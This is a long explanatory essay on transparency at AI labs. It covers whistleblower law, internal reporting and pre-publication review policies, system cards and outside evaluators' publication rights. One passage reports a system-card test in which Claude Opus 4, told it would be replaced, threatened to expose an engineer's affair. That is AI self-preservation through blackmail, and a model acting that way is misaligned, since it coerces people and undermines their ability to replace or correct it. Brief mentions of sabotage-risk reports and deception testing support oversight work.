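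In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes in some form. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

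The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That objection is weak against a bill that allows reports only to managers, Congress and officials. The labs have taken different positions on particular laws. Anthropic, for example, publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

### When British and European law protect an interview

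The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a worker who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so is in the public interest. The information has to suggest a problem on the act's list, which includes crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to anyone's health or safety. An engineer at an AI lab therefore doesn't need to show that her lab broke a law. If she tells her employer, she has little more to prove. She can also go to a regulator on an official list if the subject is one that regulator covers and she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true.

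The rules for telling a journalist are much stricter. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must have acted reasonably in the circumstances. Normally one of these conditions must apply too:

- The worker has already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.
- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will punish them for telling it or the regulator.
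- No listed regulator covers the problem, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

A worker can skip this last group of conditions if the problem is "exceptionally serious", though the other requirements remain. A model that helps people make a dangerous virus might well count. The engineer would still be wise to warn her managers before she talks to the reporter, because an employment tribunal will consider whom she told and whether she followed the company's procedure. It would probably also matter whether she gave the reporter the test result or the prompts that produced it. The UK has no single AI regulator, so she might struggle to find a listed body that covered her concern. That would make it easier to justify going to the press.

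The act also cancels any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore cannot stop its British staff from making one. But the act protects only disclosures of information, and a general remark such as "Google cares more about contracts than about people" probably doesn't contain enough information to qualify. The act also doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which could affect staff who know official secrets through the company's military work.

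EU law gives less protection to staff who warn of a danger that breaks no law. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain European laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A "breach" can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a release that is lawful in California may still break EU law. An engineer could report such a release to the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous channel for these reports.

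She could then speak publicly if the authorities took no appropriate action, normally within three months. She could speak publicly at once if she had reasonable grounds to think that the danger was imminent or obvious. She could also do so if a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence. OpenAI (2026) lists similar exceptions for European staff in its internal reporting policy, but words one too broadly: it allows an employee to go public after an unanswered internal report, whereas the directive also requires a report to an authority. Someone who relied on OpenAI's summary could lose the protection.

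### How OpenAI rewrote its internal policy

OpenAI's policy may affect more employees than any of these statutes, because most people with a concern start by telling somebody at work. In the October 2024 version, OpenAI defined a concern about AI safety as a violation of law, regulation or company policy (OpenAI, 2024). It classed worries about a product launch as concerns about "business or policy decisions", which went to the team in charge of the subject. The engineer's complaint might therefore have gone to the people who had decided to release the model.

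The January 2026 version covers much more. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's rules for testing dangerous abilities). An employee can send a concern to the compliance department, anonymously if they like, and the department may pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

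However, OpenAI treats these safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct such as fraud. Somebody who reports fraud should hear back within two business days and normally get an update within 30 days, but safety concerns have no such deadlines. Under the policy, the review of a safety concern checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. The engineer could be right about the virus and still learn only that the proper executives had considered it. This is a defensible way to handle honest disagreements about risk, but it leaves the decision with the company's leaders.

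Staff also got a clearer right to report outside the company. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it did not prohibit reports to agencies that enforce laws. It now tells staff that they are "always free" to report to an outside authority without warning the company first, and it has added Congress to the authorities it lists. It also mentions the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. But OpenAI has removed the older policy's ban on staff trying to identify people who report anonymously, and now says only that it cannot access the data that would identify them.

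The policy still does not allow staff to take concerns to reporters. The 2024 version listed "leaks" as a security concern, and the 2026 version lists "media leaks" as misconduct, which OpenAI asks staff to report. If the engineer tells a colleague that she has spoken to a newspaper, the colleague is therefore asked to report her. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* announcement (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and justifies the ban on revealing trade secrets by the technology's importance to US national security. That justification is stronger for protecting model weights than for hiding a failed test.

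### Anthropic, Google and the campaign for published policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began a campaign to get AI labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI (2025) noted that OpenAI had already done so after the scandal over its exit agreements, but that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. In the campaign's launch post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI complained that the public and the labs' own staff had to trust companies to handle concerns well. As a second step, it wanted evidence of whether the policies worked.

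AIWI's scoring system measures only openness, so a company could score highly by publishing a bad policy or figures that show retaliation against whistleblowers. Publishing a policy still helps, because outsiders can criticize it and staff can read it before they join or without alerting anyone to their interest.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that it planned to share more soon, and it published a whistleblowing policy in December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because it covers only suspected failures to follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. An Anthropic engineer could use it to report that the company had skipped a promised test, but would need another channel if the company had kept all its promises and the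 model still seemed dangerous. OpenAI's 2026 policy is broader on paper.

Google's public code of conduct prohibits retaliation against staff who report possible violations of the code, company policies or the law. It ends by urging staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. The code is general and has no procedure for a researcher who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release. Google also tells staff not to reveal confidential information to the press.

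OpenAI published its new version less than a month after Anthropic published its policy. The campaign probably helped, since it had asked for this, but SB 53 also came into force between the two announcements. The law requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, so both companies had to review their procedures anyway. According to The Information, one unnamed company sent the organization behind the campaign a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also reported the letter, as an example of how differently the labs have reacted to whistleblowing.

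### Why lawmakers prefer regulators to reporters

Legislators have good reasons to favour officials over reporters. A regulator can demand test records and question the people who ran the tests, while a reporter usually has to rely on the documents a source brings. Officials can also keep the details secret. If a newspaper reports that a model gives out virus instructions before the lab fixes it, some readers may try to get them. A supporter of the federal bill, quoted by Senator Coons (2025), called it a "safety valve" that would get national security concerns to regulators before they caused harm.

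A confidential report to a regulator is also fairer to the company if the employee is mistaken. The regulator can close the case if it finds that a later test resolved the concern, while a newspaper's correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original story.

But a regulator can act only within its powers. If no law forbids the release, the California attorney general may agree with the engineer's report and still be unable to stop the lab. The public wouldn't know about the report, so it couldn't press legislators to change the law. A newspaper story could at least start that debate. Officials may also have their own interests. Staff who objected to Google's and OpenAI's military contracts were criticizing something the US government wanted, so they had little reason to expect its agencies to take their side.

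British and European rules let workers go to the press when the official route fails or the danger is too serious to wait. These conditions are hard to judge in advance, and a worker who gets them wrong may lose their job. The EU's normal three-month wait is also long for AI, since a lab can release a model and its successor in that time. Still, an engineer in London has some chance of keeping her job after giving an interview. In San Francisco, the law would protect her if she reported to the attorney general, but not if she spoke to a reporter.

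## Company review of staff research before publication

An engineer at an AI lab who can't safely give an interview may still be able to publish her findings in a paper. AI labs publish a great deal of research, and reporters use it to learn things that no spokesperson would volunteer. But staff usually need permission for this too, through pre-publication review, in which the company approves a staff member's paper, post or talk before it becomes public.

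### From draft to decision

Labs keep most of their review procedures private, but large companies generally follow similar steps. An economist at an AI lab might find, for example, that firms hired 15% fewer junior programmers after buying the lab's coding model. She would submit her draft through an internal system, usually some weeks before the journal or conference deadline.

Reviewers first look for secrets and dangerous details. Her draft might name a customer or reveal how many people use the model, and the company can fairly ask her to remove either. A paper on hacking would need a closer check because readers might copy the method. But a reviewer could also call the 15% figure commercially sensitive. The company may well want to hide it, although no competitor could use it to build a better model.

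Company lawyers check a paper for privacy and copyright problems, and for conflicts with what the company has told investors. If a researcher wrote that the company's model had put junior programmers out of work, somebody could quote the paper in a lawsuit. A lawyer might suggest writing instead that hiring fell after firms adopted the model. This wording protects the company, and it is also more accurate if the study can't prove what caused the fall.

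The communications team may comment on the title, the summary and the release date. It might ask a researcher who found falling employment at some firms to add that the same firms hired more senior programmers, which readers benefit from knowing if it is true. One way to tell a fair request from an attempt to control the message is to ask whether the company would have made it if the result had been flattering. For example, a company is managing its image if it demands three paragraphs of context for a finding of falling employment but none for a finding of rising wages.

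The company then approves the paper, delays it, asks for a rewrite or rejects it. Rejection is the most obvious form of control, but it may not be the most common. After five rounds of comments the economist may give up, and the company can truthfully say that it never rejected her paper. Colleagues who watched her struggle may choose safer subjects.

### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Some of the best evidence about this kind of review comes from Google in 2020, because Reuters interviewed staff and saw internal correspondence and a draft. Its report, published in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), described a rule that apparently began that June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's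 own services. This was in addition to Google's existing checks of papers for trade secrets.

Reuters described changes to three papers:

| Subject | In the draft or before review | In the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | Concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no mention of Google products |
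| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference, with a separate mention of fixing inaccurate translations |
| Models that reproduce their training data | Warnings about copyright and European privacy law | The technical finding, without the legal warnings |

The first paper is the clearest case of message control. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from real challenges. The published version listed possible benefits where the earlier one had listed dangers. Google's changes to the third paper are easier to defend, because its authors were not necessarily experts in European law and readers still learned that a model could reproduce personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel.

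Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said blocking suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review would create "a serious problem of censorship". Her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had just left Google after questioning an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored work to reduce them. He also said Google required two weeks for review and had received the paper a day before its deadline.

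Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. This is one person's experience, but it suggests Google held Gebru's paper to a standard it did not apply to everyone. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process. The paper came out anyway in March 2021. It had co-authors from the University of Washington, whom Google could not order to withdraw it.

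Google promised changes in February 2021, the same month it dismissed Mitchell and accused her of copying confidential files. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), executives told staff that a questionnaire would assess projects for risk and that most papers would need no extra vetting. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google wrote that it had made its research review more consistent and transparent. A questionnaire helps authors predict what reviewers will ask, but it doesn't let outsiders see how many papers Google changed or refused.

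### DeepMind's tighter rules

By 2025 Google had a much stronger commercial reason to hold papers back. In 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

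*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Such a delay is a reasonable compromise if it protects a new method and the paper then appears in full. But six months is a long time in AI, and a paper on a model's weaknesses may be of little use once the company has replaced the model.

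Protecting methods doesn't explain all the reported restrictions. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind also stopped papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competing ones. Some researchers said it had also blocked work on flaws in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. Those models included OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind denied this to the Financial Times and said the lab routinely published such work after giving the other company time to fix the flaw. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

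The seven scientists' accounts are good evidence that publishing became harder, but weaker evidence about why DeepMind stopped any particular paper, since outsiders can't read the drafts. Researchers also have a personal interest in publishing. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer".

The head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. This may overstate the effect, because the reported embargo applied to generative AI and not to all of the lab's science.

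There are no reports that DeepMind has since relaxed the rules, and it has had more trouble keeping researchers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. Zeki's founder said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, but staff also mentioned low morale, rich offers from competitors and the chance to own shares before a public offering. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which also have secrets to protect, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for most of them.

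### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Complaints about review at OpenAI began before the dispute over its economists. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as writing that the company's output was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's publication policies, which makes his complaint harder to dismiss as a general dislike of review.

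Fortune (2024) reported that when Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his team and moved its staff to other teams. OpenAI put the team's economic researchers under a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm that AI might do, such as job losses. WIRED's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

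One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Gizmodo's summary makes the message sound harsher, as if he had said the team was already little more than an advocacy arm. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He now works on evaluation methods at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. While at OpenAI, he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* page.

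Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", it should build solutions as well as point out problems. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the economists did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause, and that their research had expanded since Chatterji arrived.

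Kwon's argument is reasonable if it means that OpenAI should try to help people whose jobs its products threaten, but it becomes an argument for controlling research if a paper has to wait until the company has a solution. Governments and workers might find their own solutions sooner if they knew about the problem.

WIRED doesn't identify a finished paper that OpenAI refused to publish, or show a draft before and after review, as Reuters could in Google's case, so readers can't judge whether the disputed findings were sound. A manager may reject a study with negative findings because it is weak, while its author sincerely believes that the company is hiding the truth. The four sources may also have heard about the same events from one another. However, the memo and the parting message show that senior people knew about the disagreement and took it seriously.

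OpenAI has since published research on job losses, including an April 2026 framework for working out which jobs would face pressure first. Its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term, which Morningstar described as countering gloomier forecasts. The same estimate could have been presented less reassuringly, since 18% of the roughly 160 million US jobs is nearly 29 million. In June, Chatterji told a central banking conference that jobs data contradicted the fear of mass unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*.

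These publications rule out a complete ban on the subject, but they don't settle the dispute. Chatterji may be right about the data, but a company that preferred reassuring results would also publish papers like these. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme in which selected outside economists carry out research projects with the company. How much this helps depends on whether they can publish unwelcome results without OpenAI's approval.

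### Putting researchers under the policy department

Researchers' managers can influence their work before anyone reviews a draft. Gizmodo noted that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, whose job includes persuading governments to adopt policies that suit the company. An economist in that department might reasonably wonder whether a paper on mass unemployment would affect her chances of promotion. In 2025, OpenAI also advertised for a labour economist who would both lead research on employment and wages and help produce "thought leadership", a business term for publications that build a company's reputation.

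Google announced a similar change in August 2026, moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, who had reviewed the internal email.

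Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that people feared the team would be worse at detecting threats. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them influence safety across its models and products.

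Google had used nearly the opposite argument two years earlier, when it said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments have some merit, since safety staff need to work with model builders as well as with each other. But Google has not said why closeness to the builders matters less now that the models are much more capable.

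The new arrangement also has precedents at the company. A small team that checked projects against Google's AI principles was already in global affairs when it lost its leader and Google began to restructure it in early 2024, according to OODA Loop. Within DeepMind, one executive oversaw the legal, public policy and frontier safety teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was part of a wider reorganization. A person quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Google usually responds to underperformance with a "huge reorg". Demis Hassabis had just become DeepMind's chairman and handed daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, though he wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue to advise its leaders.

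So far there is no public evidence that global affairs has changed or withheld any of the team's results. The staff's concern is still reasonable, because the head of a lobbying department has more to lose from an embarrassing result on a weapons test than the head of a research group does. Outsiders can compare the safety results that Google publishes for new Gemini models with those from before the move. If the new results come out later or in less detail, the critics will have a stronger case.

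### What formal safety documents make public

Labs also publish safety information in documents that don't depend on a researcher deciding to write a paper. The best known is the system card, a report on a model's tests and weaknesses that a lab normally publishes when it releases the model. Google calls its version a model card. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper while they worked at Google.

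| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | A model's abilities, test results and safeguards | Anyone |
| Risk report | A company's argument about how dangerous its models are | Anyone, sometimes with passages removed |
| Framework and transparency reports under California's SB 53 | How a large developer manages catastrophic risks, with a summary of its assessments for each new frontier model | Anyone, except for passages removed to protect trade secrets or security |
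| SB 53 incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents, and dangers from models that the company uses itself | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Model reports under the EU's code of practice | A detailed account of a model's serious risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |

A lab's own publications can contain findings that a press officer would be unlikely to offer a reporter. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in a system card that its Claude Opus 4 model often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Newspapers around the world covered the result, which their reporters could find without a leak or an interview.

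SB 53 has made model cards and similar documents more dependable. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before its model card, and xAI did not publish a card for Grok 4 until the month after the model's release. Large developers must now publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model in California. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that removes a passage from a document must generally explain why and keep the full text for five years.

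Reporters need interviews less than before to learn test results, though it can still help to ask why the lab chose those tests and what would have counted as failure. They also still need sources to find out how a lab made a decision. OpenAI gave its staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune. The model's system card, published that August, showed which dangers OpenAI had tested for, but the complaint about the rushed schedule came from people who talked to reporters. The public learned of David Robinson's objections to OpenAI's culture from his essay, not from the safety reports he had written.

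Formal documents usually give a company's conclusion without the argument that led to it. Google (2026), for example, says that experts review its AI launches to confirm that they meet rigorous standards, but a reader can't tell from this whether an expert ever voted against a launch and lost. Labs can publish internal disagreement. In October 2025, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by an internal team whose job was to look for flaws in the report's argument. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and SB 53 doesn't require other labs to do the same.

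Abandoned studies are harder still to find. Medicine shows how much they can matter, because US drug companies have to register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees the results even if no journal publishes them. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the published papers. The trials had a 94% success rate according to the papers, but only 51% according to the FDA's analysis. Most of the unsuccessful trials were not published, and several others were published in a way that made them look successful.

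Nobody can make the same comparison for AI labs, because they have no public register of the studies they begin. A lab could publish a short entry whenever a team starts a study of jobs, mental health or dangerous abilities, and later add whether the team finished it. The entry wouldn't need to reveal training methods. Some studies would go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as bad data or a researcher changing jobs, but reporters would at least know which ones to ask about.

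## Company control over what outside evaluators publish

Readers can't see what a lab leaves out of its own papers and system cards, so several labs have begun to let outside evaluators check. These are organisations independent of the lab that test its models or examine its safety practices. Reporters can quote their findings without relying on the lab's spokespeople. But the lab chooses which evaluators get access, and its contracts with them may also give it some control over what they publish.

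### Why evaluators need access, and what they agree to

Anyone can test a model after its release. Before then, an evaluator needs the lab's permission, as well as its help to learn how staff use the model or what safeguards surround it. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

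In return, evaluators promise to keep secrets and often accept limits on what they may publish. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, or even which company made it, and they use codenames to discuss it. The public may therefore not know that an evaluation is happening.

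Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for this arrangement. Some safety information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants to show this information to evaluators, who can then give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The public benefits only if the evaluators can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes.

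### What readers can infer from a report, or from silence

The table ranks the powers a company may want, from strongest to weakest. The last row is a right the evaluator holds against the company.

| Power | What the company can do | What readers can infer from a favourable report | What readers can infer if no report appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Hold back a report until it approves the text | Little: the company may have bargained over any sentence | The company may have refused, or never replied |
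| Veto | Block a finished report, but not reword it | The evaluator was satisfied with this model | The findings may have been bad, if there was an evaluation |
| Redaction right | Remove passages | The evaluator was satisfied, perhaps for reasons that readers can't check | Little, unless the evaluator gave up on a report that had lost too much |
| Delay | Postpone publication | The evaluator was satisfied, perhaps with a model that the lab has since replaced | The report may still be coming |
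| Limits on staff | Watch evaluators at work, or bar them from working at two labs at once | The evaluator was satisfied, but may not have seen how other labs work | Little: the evaluator may be short of people |
| Right to disclose removals | Nothing: this right belongs to the evaluator | Whether the conclusion depends on hidden evidence | Nothing, unless the right also covers blocked reports |

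The right to sign off on a report is stronger than a veto because a company can use it to change what the published report contains. The company can keep asking for changes until the evaluator gives in, much as rounds of comments can wear down a staff researcher. A veto doesn't change the text and mainly keeps reports from being published.

Suppose that there are 20 models and that 8 of them have serious problems. An evaluator examines 10 models, including 4 of the bad ones, and always reaches the right answer. The labs veto every unfavourable report. Readers then see six favourable reports, all correct, and learn nothing about the other 14 models. Of those 14, 8 have serious problems:

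8 / 14 ≈ 57%

The figure for all 20 models is 40%, so the absence of a report on a model is only moderate evidence that it failed. But if readers knew which ten models the evaluator had examined, they could work out which four had failed. A veto therefore hides much more when the evaluation is secret. In practice, it may also weaken the favourable reports, because an evaluator who expects a veto has a reason to soften the text.

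Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed in METR's pilot and had no right to approve the final report. But METR let any participant that had not yet approved the use of its private information leave silently. This gave companies some of the benefit of a veto, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

How much a company can remove from a report depends on how its redaction right is worded. A right to remove instructions for making a weapon leaves nearly all of a safety report intact, but a right to remove anything that isn't already public could cover most of the evidence. The effect of a delay depends on its length. METR sent the pilot companies a draft one week before publication and made small corrections, which did readers almost no harm. A six-month delay, like DeepMind's embargo on some of its own papers, could harm them far more.

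### The talks that Reuters reported

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

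Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. To prevent this, they discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

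*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the sources as saying that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it said it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

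Reuters' sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what each side asked for in a private negotiation. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it held the strongest power in the table over some evaluators. Its reason is only partly convincing. A new firm may well misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret, but Anthropic could point out mistakes and remove secrets without needing approval over the whole report. New firms may also be the least willing to resist, because they hope for more work.

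Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, according to which the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be far more freedom than either company described in its reply, so such a term is evidently not standard.

The trade-secret worry is hard to dismiss because the same fact can matter to both competitors and the public. For example, a figure for how much AI has sped up a lab's own research could help a competitor judge how far behind it is and help the public judge how quickly the technology might become dangerous. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap led to arguments and redactions.

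### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

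METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A statement at the top sets out the terms of publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them.

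Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, which people worried about a race to build dangerous AI should take seriously. But a right that allowed Anthropic to remove most of the best evidence does not seem "narrow".

METR used its right to disclose the redactions to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. Readers therefore know that they are taking much of the assessment on trust. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Redacting such evidence does readers more harm, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

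A second report from the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an evaluator can add despite redactions. It covered a document that Anthropic had published in August, and METR had also read a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

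*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of Anthropic's document. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could easily have imagined a figure well below two and would not have known how uncertain the company was.

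METR has also judged redactions that Anthropic made to its own documents. METR (2025) read a report on sabotage risk with and without the redacted passages, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. If readers trust METR's judgment, these reviews give them some protection against a company that removes embarrassing material and cites security as the reason.

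### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, mostly through separate tests of particular abilities. In mid-November 2026, it announced longer-term agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings.

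Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. An evaluator can refuse the delay, but may find that hard if it wants to be invited back. The agreed scope can also limit what a report covers. An evaluator with permission to study one safeguard may be free to publish everything it learns, but still know nothing about other teams' work.

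Anthropic and OpenAI have similar terms for their most trusted evaluators. Neither company can veto what they publish, but both can redact it. At Anthropic, METR has the right to disclose whether its findings depend on hidden evidence. This is more useful than the practice OpenAI described to Reuters, under which evaluators could mention large cuts, because deleting one number can matter more than deleting ten pages. But OpenAI announced its terms for four organisations together, while Anthropic has reserved its best terms for METR.

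### Criticism that evaluators publish, and criticism they leave out

Anthropic's redaction rights have not stopped METR from criticizing the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim. It objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

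Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the evaluator thought before the company responded. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, so the review doesn't show how the company would react to an evaluator who thought a model was too dangerous to use.

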